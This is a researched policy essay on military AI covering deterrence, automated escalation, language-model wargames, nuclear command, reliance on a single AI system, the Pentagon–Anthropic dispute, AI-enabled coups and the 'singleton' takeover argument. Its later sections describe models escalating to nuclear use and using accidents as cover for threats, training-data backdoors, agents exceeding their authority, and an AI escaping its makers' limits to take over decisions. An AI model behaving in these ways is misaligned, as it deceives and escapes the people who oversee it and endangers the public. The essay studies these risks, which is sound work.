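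In *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a policy guide for Britain and the United States, Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) argue that human-machine teams can strengthen deterrence. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit. They propose an "offset strategy", in which armed forces use their own strengths to make up for an enemy's advantages. Against the Soviet Union, the United States relied on better precision weapons. China may match Western technology. It also has the industry to replace its losses and is close to where a war would probably take place.

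The main argument that human-machine teams strengthen deterrence is that they would put fewer soldiers at risk. Kaushal and colleagues think that rivals may doubt Western resolve in distant wars where national survival isn't at stake. A rival that believes this could try to kill enough British and American soldiers to make both countries withdraw, without having to defeat them. If cheap uncrewed machines replace soldiers in most of the dangerous roles, that plan stops working. The machines would also help Western forces enter heavily defended areas, which would inflict heavier losses on the rival.

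Software would help staffs plan faster and produce more options, so a rival would have to prepare for more of them. It should also improve awareness. For example, long-range sonar can detect submarines, but navies can't use it alone because it gives too many false alarms, which machine learning could filter out.

Speed adds most to a defender's credibility against a quick land grab. Suppose an attacker needs three days to take an island, and the defender needs four to identify the invasion fleet, agree on a plan and move its forces. The attacker can expect to finish before anyone arrives. If the defender needs only one day, its promise to stop the invasion becomes believable even though its forces are no larger. This assumes that politicians can also decide within a day, and planning software won't help much if the cabinet is divided.

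The evidence for this is mostly expert judgement, gathered at three workshops between November 2022 and February 2023. Kaushal and colleagues acknowledge that the West won't have a lasting lead in AI and that opponents will adapt. For instance, if an army depends on a few skilled operators, an enemy may attack where they live, as Iraq did when it fired a missile at an American barracks in Saudi Arabia in 1991.

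Demonstrating the new abilities is also riskier than showing off a new destroyer, because an opponent who watches software at work may learn how to fool it. Many of the proposed tools would be just as useful for attack as for defence. Swarms that overwhelm air defences could help the United States protect an ally near China, but Chinese planners could reasonably see them as preparation for a first strike.

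### When nobody is on board

Lower casualties may also make governments more willing to take risks. *Summary Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, from the American research organisation CNA, warns that governments may use uncrewed systems more readily because none of their own people are in danger, and that these systems offer new ways to escalate deliberately.

Losing an uncrewed machine tends to cause less of a crisis than losing a crewed one. Kaushal and colleagues contrast Iran's shooting down of an American Global Hawk drone in 2019 with the Soviet Union's shooting down of Gary Powers' U-2 spy plane. But if everyone expects a mild reaction, shooting at drones becomes more tempting. The rules for uncrewed aircraft are also less clear. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2024), describes a Russian fighter that flew in front of an uncrewed aircraft and dumped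 fuel. This would have broken the US-Russian agreement on incidents at sea if the aircraft had carried a crew.

### How a crisis could outrun people

Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait, and neither wants a war. One learns that the other can now plan and launch a missile attack in five minutes, while its own commanders need thirty. It fears losing its ships before it can reply, so it cuts its own time to five minutes with software that carries out some responses automatically. Both sides now have less time to think, and neither has gained an advantage.

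If a patrol boat strays across a border, one side's software might put its air defences on alert. The other side's software might then classify the alert as a threat and move missiles into firing positions. If every response is 20 per cent stronger than the act that provoked it, the confrontation will be about six times as intense after ten responses. If every response is 20 per cent weaker, it will shrink to about a tenth of its original intensity. The rules in the software, not its speed, determine which of these happens. But ten responses take ten days at one a day and only ten minutes at one a minute, which leaves leaders much less time to notice the problem and call each other.

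Leaders might pull a destroyer back to calm a crisis. A human opponent could recognise the gesture, especially after a phone call, but software trained on past attacks might classify it as a move to a better firing position. If a missile then hits a ship, the victims can't easily tell whether a president ordered the launch, a captain panicked or a program followed its rules. They have some reason to assume the attack was deliberate, because they could lose the rest of the fleet if they mistake a deliberate attack for an accident. The uncertainty could also help a government that wants peace, since it can accept the other side's claim of a malfunction, though that claim will become less believable each time someone uses it.

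Kaushal and colleagues describe a similar effect in finance, where algorithmic trading gave individual traders more control but made the market as a whole more complex and uncertain. A stock exchange can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody has the power to halt two hostile navies in the same way.

Scharre describes a battlefield "singularity" in which people can't keep up with AI, and Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's command college also writes about this idea. The retired American general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain call a similar development "hyperwar". Scharre writes that people might still choose to start such a war but could lose the ability to limit it or end it when they wanted.

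Scharre describes a gradual path to this point. Armies would first use AI to control small swarms of drones and later, perhaps, thousands of units spread across a battlefield, since software can direct more subordinates at once than a human commander can. He thinks wars beyond human control are unlikely in the near or even medium term. A crisis like the one in the strait could happen much sooner, because two automated air-defence systems with badly chosen rules might be enough to start the shooting.

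### The thinking machines wargame

RAND explored these dangers in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 study of conventional conflict by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. Players had AI and autonomous systems among their forces and could choose how much autonomy to give them. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows worse although neither side intended it.

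The players also used the autonomy settings to show resolve. A commander who switches a missile battery to automatic warns the enemy that nobody will be there to reconsider before it fires. Because the threat is harder to withdraw, it is both more believable and more dangerous. The warning works only if the enemy notices it, and a software setting is much harder to see than a division moving up to the border.

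Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. They also conclude that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. One likely reason is that an attacker who kills soldiers must expect retaliation. If so, the machines that make defence cheaper for Britain and the United States could also make both countries look less committed. However, Wong and colleagues' wargame suggested that other countries might not see a switch to uncrewed forces as a sign of weaker security commitment.

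RAND describes the study as exploratory. One game can show how automated forces might start an unwanted escalation, but it can't show how likely that is.

A more controlled experiment gives less cause for alarm. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a randomised trial that used crisis simulations in early 2023 to test how people respond when they are unsure how much AI a rival great power has. Different levels of AI had no observable effect on strategy, and players generally tried to combine several instruments of power. This is evidence against the idea that a rival's AI will make leaders panic. But the trial didn't test how automated systems react to each other, so it doesn't settle the problem in the strait.

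One way to reduce that problem is to agree on rules for how uncrewed vehicles avoid collisions. Experts in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China rejects or breaks them, according to Breaking Defense. Restraint by one side may still help limit a confrontation in the strait. If one side's responses are 20 per cent stronger than the provocation and the other's are 20 per cent weaker, each pair of responses shrinks the confrontation by 4 per cent. However, an opponent may learn to exploit the side that holds back.

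### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries, though the early experiments used models that are now obsolete. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated eight nations, all run by the same model, that chose from 27 kinds of action over 14 simulated days. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, showed some form of escalation. Most escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons.

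In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a US-China wargame that had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

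At least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached the level of strategic nuclear threats. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

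Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower nuclear level, and a random accident built into the game escalated that choice to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, though all could reduce their level of violence.

The figures for tactical use may be too high because Payne counts every action at or above a certain point on the scale, including strategic threats. In one game, Claude described such a threat as "staying below actual nuclear use".

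The games do illustrate some of the dangers in the strait. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games, and only the side that had one knew it was an accident. The models sometimes used their own accidents as cover for deliberate threats. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models because they had learned that it would hold back. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold every time.

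The rules of the game explain some of this aggression. Territory generally went to the side that took the more extreme action, and a large enough lead won the game. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. In some scenarios, a model was also warned that the opportunity might not come again. No people played under these rules for comparison. Payne notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

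### Advice instead of command

Jensen and colleagues, who work at CSIS and at Scale AI, the maker of Donovan, asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, for advice on 151 nuclear policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Each model chose a course of action from a fixed list and answered every version of each scenario five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

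These rates look very different from Payne's, but he counted whole games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. If each of two players had an independent 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons each turn, about 48 per cent of 16-turn games would include nuclear use. A small risk per decision adds up quickly in a long crisis, though repetition alone doesn't explain a figure of 95 per cent.

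The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would see a confident answer and not know that the next might be different. Asking the same question several times would easily reveal the problem.

The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear strategy. Adding sentences to the prompt about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate by 8 percentage points, so whoever writes the prompt could influence the advice. The benchmark has no human answers, so it is unclear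 whether experts would have been more cautious or more consistent.

Payne's games, in which a model played the president and its choice was final, are weak evidence of how a human president advised by a model would act. A human president can ask generals and allies for their views, demand another option or do nothing, and has reason to fear nuclear war in a way that a model may not.

The way a question is posed also affects how models answer. Several models refuse when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) therefore presented the choice as a move in an academic game about a fictional resource called "oranium", and all nine models answered. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of them recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Because the models' behaviour changes this much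 with framing or language, it is a poor guide to what a staff officer would get from a military system.

The advice might still influence people. Rivera and colleagues warn that leaders could come to approve it with little thought, as hurried reviewers may approve targets. But the trainee Army strategists in the July 2025 exercise chose a far less aggressive course than their software first recommended. To find out which response is more common, researchers could give some officers aggressive advice, others cautious advice and others none, then compare their decisions. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls for a similarly scientific approach to wargames with AI players, including calibrating the players.

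### Who controls nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count seven nuclear-armed states that have said this in some form: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Their count leaves out the other two, North Korea and Israel. The UN General Assembly has also passed non-binding resolutions on military AI. In 2023, US Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would require human oversight of nuclear launch decisions.

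These commitments are about the final decision. A president could keep all of them and still order a launch because of a false warning from software. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported that experts at a RAND workshop already feared commanders might launch strikes after AI assistants had received wrong information.

The same experts thought that better intelligence analysis could be destabilising even if it was accurate. Suppose a country hides 100 mobile nuclear missiles so that some will survive a surprise attack. If a rival can find 90 of them, ten survive, which is still enough to make attacking very dangerous. If the rival can find 99, only one survives. The country may then build more missiles, keep them ready to fire or let lower-ranking officers launch them. It might do this even if the rival's AI can't find the missiles, because, as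 RAND points out, an opponent's beliefs about a capability matter whether or not it exists.

A country in that position might also want to automate its retaliation, so that an attacker couldn't prevent it by killing the country's leaders. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) that suggests automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. That gives a government a reason to break its promise, or at least to hint that it has. Other governments would find it hard to check, since satellite photos of missile silos can't show whether a person has to approve a launch.

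A promise of human control would therefore be more useful if it also covered the warning systems. Nuclear-armed states could agree, for example, never to launch on a warning that only one AI system has analysed. A leader would then need confirmation from separate sensors and from analysts who hadn't seen the AI system's conclusion.

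## What goes wrong when a whole force depends on one AI system?

Confirmation from separate sensors and analysts helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. When a whole force uses one AI system, one mistake can reach every headquarters at once. This can already happen with a shared platform such as Maven, where people keep the authority to decide, but a machine commander would also issue orders based on the mistake.

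### The same mistake in five headquarters

Suppose an enemy parks dummy missile launchers in a forest, and each of five headquarters has a 5 per cent chance of believing they are real. If the five judge independently, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million, and the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. If all five accept the answer of one model with the same 5 per cent error rate, they are right or wrong together, so both chances are 5 per cent. The average number of mistaken headquarters is 0.25 in both cases, but with a shared model mistakes are less frequent and always affect all five.

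Most real forces would fall somewhere in between. Their headquarters might use different models but feed them the same satellite pictures. One simple way to represent this is to assume that in a fraction c of cases something they share settles the answer for all five, and that otherwise they judge independently. If p is each headquarters' chance of error, then

P(all five wrong) = cp + (1 − c)p⁵

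P(at least one wrong) = cp + (1 − c)[1 − (1 − p)⁵]

With p at 5 per cent, the results are:

| | All five wrong | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (c = 0) | 0.00003% | 23% |
| Partly shared (c = 0.2) | 1% | 19% |
| Half shared (c = 0.5) | 2.5% | 14% |
| One model (c = 1) | 5% | 5% |

Even a little sharing makes total failure much more likely. At c = 0.2, it is about 30,000 times as likely as with full independence, while the chance of at least one failure barely changes. A ministry that buys five models and multiplies their error rates together will badly underestimate the risk that all five fail.

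Whether a shared model is worse depends on the consequences of a mistake. If one deceived headquarters wastes a few missiles but five deceived headquarters lose the war, the shared model is much more dangerous. If any one headquarters could start a nuclear war by reacting to a false warning, the shared model is far better, because the chance of error is 5 per cent rather than the 23 per cent with separate models.

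The wargames already described offer a hint that different companies' models behave alike. Three companies' models made similar numbers of dual-use strikes in Drinkall's benchmark, and no model in Payne's nuclear games chose a concession. Some of this similarity surely came from the rules and menus, which were the same for every model. But the companies also train their models on much of the same public text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

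One clear advantage of a shared system is that corrections spread as fast as errors. If one headquarters discovers that the launchers are dummies, the platform can relabel them on every map within seconds. But someone still has to discover the error, and five commanders who see the same label may treat their agreement as confirmation, even though all five labels came from one model.

### One system for the enemy to study

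Armies deceived each other's headquarters long before AI. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade German commanders that the main invasion would come near Calais. An enemy of an AI-equipped force can use the same methods and also attack the software. It might disguise a vehicle so that an image model mislabels it, plant false reports in the data that the platform combines, or tamper with the examples that developers use to train the next version. This last kind of attack is hard to notice because the model may behave normally until its input contains a pattern the attacker chose.

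An enemy gains more from finding a trick that works against an AI system when the whole force uses that system, because the trick then works everywhere. If the force used five different systems, the enemy might need five tricks and might not know which headquarters used which system. An enemy that steals a copy of the system can also practise against it in private until it finds a trick. The person who beat a strong Go program in 2023 exploited a hidden weakness of this sort, and a hostile intelligence service could spend far more on looking for one.

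Corrupted data could also spread between countries. Some US allies share intelligence with Washington through Maven, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC article republished by MyJoyOnline. A false report in one country's files could therefore appear on another country's map, and officers there would know less about its source.

There is little public evidence about deception of real command systems. A change in the weather, without enemy interference, made one of the 18th Airborne Corps' algorithms perform worse, and DASH 3 did not test its tools against planted reports.

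The best counterargument is that combining many sources makes some deceptions harder. An inflatable tank may look right in a photograph, but it has no hot engine and sends no radio messages. A platform with 179 data sources could flag the mismatch more reliably than a tired analyst. The Allies fooled human officers in 1944 by making several kinds of evidence agree, which takes far more effort than placing a few dummies in a field.

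This protection is weaker when the false entry is in a source that everyone trusts. The main targeting database reportedly still listed the school in Minab as a military site years after the site had changed. That error came from neglect, but an enemy with access to such a database could produce the same result on purpose.

### Losing the service

A platform can also fail without an enemy attack. In November 2026, thousands of customers of large American banks ran into technical failures, and some withdrew cash. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed security patches, including one at J.P. Morgan, and compared the trouble to a sore arm after a vaccination, according to CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Nov. 22, 2026* (2026). If he is right, patches meant to protect the banks' systems disrupted them. A faulty patch to a platform that every headquarters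 uses could cause similar failures across an army in the middle of a battle.

Governments can also order a company to switch off a model. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to disable a powerful new model over security concerns, as PBS News Hour's *Anthropic disables AI model after U.S. security directive* (2026) reported. A defence ministry that rents a model from a foreign company has to plan for a similar order from that company's government.

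The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the most useful case for judging dependence on a supplier. Claude had been available for classified government work since 2024 and had become part of Maven. Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked for the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused two of these, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CBS News that no AI company had done more to work with the US military, and that Anthropic had been the first to put its models on the classified cloud.

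On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk and gave the Pentagon six months to stop using its products. The label normally applies to companies from countries that threaten the United States. The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

Palantir had built some of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude and would have to rebuild parts of the software, according to *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, a Reuters report carried by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. A few days later, Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered that Maven become a permanent programme. Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) noted a complication, which was that Maven still used Claude to analyse its data.

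Officials kept using Claude during the war. They fed it data from Maven to identify possible targets, and often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors, according to MyJoyOnline. On 5 October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than seven months after Hegseth's order and over a month past his deadline. People familiar with the work said Claude had still been in use the week before. (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) gives the deadline as 30 September, which would make the delay much shorter.)

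Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon's switch from Anthropic's models had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as replacements, along with Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can run on their own computers (Clubic, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). But Palantir sells Maven, and a former senior defence official told the BBC that people had worried about moving to other tools. Lauren Kahn, who co-wrote the West Point study, took the delay as a sign that such models "are not just plug and play".

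### Two courts and an open question

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of them. She found that the law didn't support it and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe explains the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). According to the government's evidence, Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused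 to cooperate during a real operation. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that the law didn't require Anthropic to have hostile intentions, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority still considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory issue updates. The law firm objects that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and asks whether a haulage company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would also count as a supply-chain risk.

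On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the ban stands for now.

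The two sides also describe the restrictions differently. On 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a far broader restriction than the two uses in the original dispute. He also said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In October, a spokesperson had gone further, telling MeriTalk for *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether.

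Whatever the courts decide, the Pentagon had reason to worry about relying on one supplier. A company's training choices can affect what a model will do in an emergency, even if nobody at the company changes it afterward. In the war, however, the Pentagon caused the interruption itself by banning the model a day before it began a major campaign. The model didn't fail during the war, and the Pentagon kept using it because it had no replacement ready.

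The outcome is a mildly encouraging sign that a language model inside a platform can be replaced. The replacement took more than half a year, but Maven kept running. Replacing Maven itself would be much harder. Its managers say it has taken over the work of six to ten other systems, and the Pentagon may no longer be able to go back to them.

### Soldiers who can't refuse

The supplier dispute was partly about whether a machine should be able to refuse an order. The same question is central to the fear that a leader, a general or a company insider could use military AI to seize power.

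*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to govern, so a leader who wants to break the law has to persuade or frighten many of them. In August 1991, for example, members of a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. If AI systems replaced the soldiers and officers, there would be nobody left who could refuse.

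Suppose a plot needs the help of 20 officers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the plot has a 12 per cent chance of staying secret. If it needs only two technicians, each with the same chance of exposing it, that rises to 81 per cent. In practice, officers influence one another. A few early refusals may encourage others, which makes a large group of people an even better safeguard once resistance has started, but the same influence means a plot can succeed if the first few officers go along.

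Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which advanced AI could make a coup easier. Designers could openly build systems that obey the head of an institution above everyone else. An insider could secretly train a system to serve a particular person, in a way that is hard for testers to detect. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves, so nobody outside the group could match their planning or cyberattacks. They consider heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies the most likely plotters, and think that established democracies are also at risk.

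A plot would be easier to carry out if one AI system ran the whole force, because corrupting that system would give the plotter control of everything it ran. If the force used five command systems, a plotter who corrupted one would still face the other four. Even a shared platform offers a plotter some opportunities. Maven, for example, shows users different information according to their role and clearance, so whoever sets those permissions could hide a troop movement from the officers most likely to object to it.

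The argument is about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development, and it rests mostly on reasoning from how past coups worked. A plotter with today's Maven would still need people to fly the aircraft and guard the ministries. Even an AI commander would depend on human troops until robots could do their jobs. Those troops could refuse an obviously unlawful order, though each might see only a small, harmless-looking part of the plan.

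Human soldiers are also an imperfect safeguard, since they have carried out many coups. An AI system that reliably refused unlawful orders might protect a constitution better than a frightened conscript would. The Pentagon, however, treated the possibility of refusal as a danger in itself. Engineers can't easily build a model that would refuse a usurper's orders without some risk that it would also refuse a lawful order in wartime.

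It is also unclear who should decide what the model refuses. The technology newsletter Platformer argued that because the law puts few limits on AI, nothing would restrain the Pentagon if Anthropic gave up its conditions. But a company's terms of service are a poor substitute for law, because voters can't change them and company leaders are among the people Davidson and colleagues worry about.

A plotter who used AI to seize power would also be taking a risk. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter pointed out that the plotter would have to trust the AI with few people left to control it, which would make it easier for the system to take power for itself. This became less far-fetched in 2026, when several AI laboratories disclosed that their own agents had exceeded their authority.

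### Forgetting how to plan without it

A force that loses its AI system can fall back on people only if they still know how to do the work. Staff officers learn to plan through practice, so an officer who has only edited an AI system's drafts may never learn to write a plan from scratch.

A headquarters would gradually lose the ability to work without the platform, and the loss would not show until the first long outage. If a fifth of its officers left every year and their replacements used only the platform, about a third of the staff would remember working without it after five years, and about a tenth after ten.

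Smaller staffs add to the problem. According to Clubic, Sankar says that planning a thousand strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Like the other claims about Maven's savings, this comes from someone with a product to sell. If it is true, and the two weeks were ten working days, even a planner who still knew how to do the job by hand would need roughly 500 working days to do it alone.

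There is little public evidence on whether Maven's users are losing their skills. In DASH 3, fewer than half of the crews' plans were workable when the crews had to do without their usual networks, which is an indirect warning. But the crews had never trained for such conditions, so the result may show mainly that a manual fallback needs practice.

Armies often give up old skills, usually for good reasons, such as sparing officers months of learning to calculate artillery fire by hand if they will never need to. Manual methods only have to be good enough to keep units supplied, stop them shooting at each other and hold a position until the system returns. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. A headquarters could practise manual methods by switching its platform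 off for one training day in 20, which seems a reasonable amount of software practice to give up.

### One good system or several

The strongest argument for a single system is that it could be better. If a ministry has 50 engineers who can test and secure military AI, it can put all of them on one model or assign ten to each of five. Suppose the larger team cuts a model's chance of error from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The single model would then have the same 1 per cent chance of total failure as five partly linked models at c = 0.2, but the chance of any failure would be 1 per cent with the single model and 19 per cent with the five.

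A single system is also easier to inspect and repair, since auditors have one set of records to read and a security team has one program to fix. Separate systems give a spy more places to break in, and breaking into any one that holds the war plan is enough to steal it. Separate systems may also fail to share information, as reportedly happened before the Minab strike.

Several systems have the advantage over one when a ministry makes them check each other. If five independent models each have a 5 per cent chance of error and the force acts only when at least three agree, the chance of a wrong majority is about 0.12 per cent. With the partial link of c = 0.2, that chance rises to 1.1 per cent, no better than the single model with the large team behind it. Buying from several companies is therefore not enough, because models that all use the same satellite feed and the same old database will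 often make the same mistake. A drone pilot or a scout who goes to look at the forest might avoid it.

A sensible force would probably share the data and the map but keep separate checks on decisions where a mistake would be disastrous. For a nuclear warning or a strike on a crowded city block, a second model with different training could examine evidence from different sensors, and any disagreement would go to people with time to investigate. Routine work such as scheduling fuel deliveries could stay with one system. Updates could go to one headquarters first, so that a bad patch wouldn't disable every headquarters at once.

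Contracts could help with supplier problems. Sankar argues that institutions should be able to switch models and keep control of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, when they need to. This serves Palantir's interests, since it makes the model replaceable but not Palantir's platform, but the advice is sound because a ministry that holds the weights can keep running a model after its maker withdraws. The ministry should also own its data in a form that a competitor's software can read, so that it can replace the platform too.

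These remedies work best for a shared platform, because commanders can compare its output with other evidence and manage without it for a while. A machine commander is harder to back up. If several AI systems had to agree before every order, the force would lose much of the speed that made machine command attractive. If one system could act alone, the backup would have to be a human staff that had followed the battle, knew the plan and had the authority to take over. A government that appointed a machine commander to save money on staff would be unlikely to keep such a team in reserve.

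## Could one AI system come to make all the decisions?

A government that appointed a machine commander and kept no staff in reserve would have trouble taking command back, but it would still share the world with governments that its machine did not control. Zweibelson's "singleton paradox" is about a machine that ends up with no rivals. Zweibelson presents it through scenarios rather than as a formal argument, but the reasoning behind them has roughly five steps:

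1. AI reaches human-level ability in every kind of thinking.
2. It improves itself rapidly until it is far more intelligent than any person.
3. The first system to get that far gains an advantage nobody can match, and stops rivals from catching up.
4. It escapes whatever limits its makers set.
5. It takes over society's decisions, including those about defence and nuclear weapons.

This argument requires all five steps to happen. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 33 per cent. But governments might also hand their decisions to a machine voluntarily, which could produce the same result without superintelligence or an escape.

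### Bostrom's idea and Zweibelson's version

Bostrom's 2005 note is mainly about how the world might be organised, and AI is only one of the things that could lead to a singleton. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. His main evidence is a historical trend from small bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international institutions. The trend is suggestive but not uniform. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up.

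He describes two main routes to a singleton. One group might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and use that lead to stop everyone else from catching up. Alternatively, support for a singleton might grow as people saw the danger of leaving global problems unsolved. A catastrophe could speed this up, just as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

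In 2023, Zweibelson allowed that a singleton might not be an AI, but in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026) he writes that Bostrom coined the word for a superintelligent AI. He also attributes the absence of a singleton so far to the limits of human intelligence. However, a democratic world republic, one of Bostrom's examples of a singleton, would need political agreement more than greater human intelligence.

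Zweibelson and Bostrom also differ on how much a singleton would control. Zweibelson's singleton makes all the significant decisions. Bostrom's could be a machine that enforced a few background conditions, such as security, and was otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. A machine that prevented every war but left taxes, schools and courts to parliaments could be a singleton in Bostrom's sense without making most decisions.

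In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the lead that could produce a singleton a "decisive strategic advantage". *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as defining this as a lead, in technology and other respects, big enough for "complete world domination". The essay notes that people who want their country to win an AI race usually choose other words. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, has written of "robust military superiority". That is a weaker condition, since a country can have the strongest army and still be unable to conquer everyone else.

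Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of one chapter of Bostrom's book, also separates the question of having such an advantage from that of using it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to rule the world, though it is doubtful that it could have. One reader commenting on the summary pointed out that the Soviet Union had recently recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent machine would be more likely than a group of people to use a decisive advantage, partly because people are wary of gambles that could destroy them.

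### From decades to a decade

In 2023 Zweibelson thought there was plenty of time to debate this. He cited Bostrom's estimate that human-level machine intelligence had a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 90 per cent chance by 2100. His companion article, *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023), put general AI "decades away, if ever possible". By February 2026 he expected AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade, and thought a superintelligent singleton might follow in under a year.

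The change is bigger than the difference in dates. The 2023 estimate was for a machine as capable as a person, with superintelligence to follow. The 2026 article defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in all relevant fields, which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Elsewhere in the article, though, AGI is a stage on the way to superintelligence, so it is hard to tell exactly what Zweibelson expects within the decade.

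Much of his evidence comes from tests, including perfect scores on the SAT (the American university entrance exam) and Elon Musk's announcement that Grok 4 had scored 44.4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Those results are from 2025, and newer models are considerably more capable. Such fast progress made it reasonable for him to bring his forecast forward. But exam scores are better evidence that AI will match experts at answering questions than that it will run a country's defence, where much of the information is missing or false.

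### Would AI improve itself quickly?

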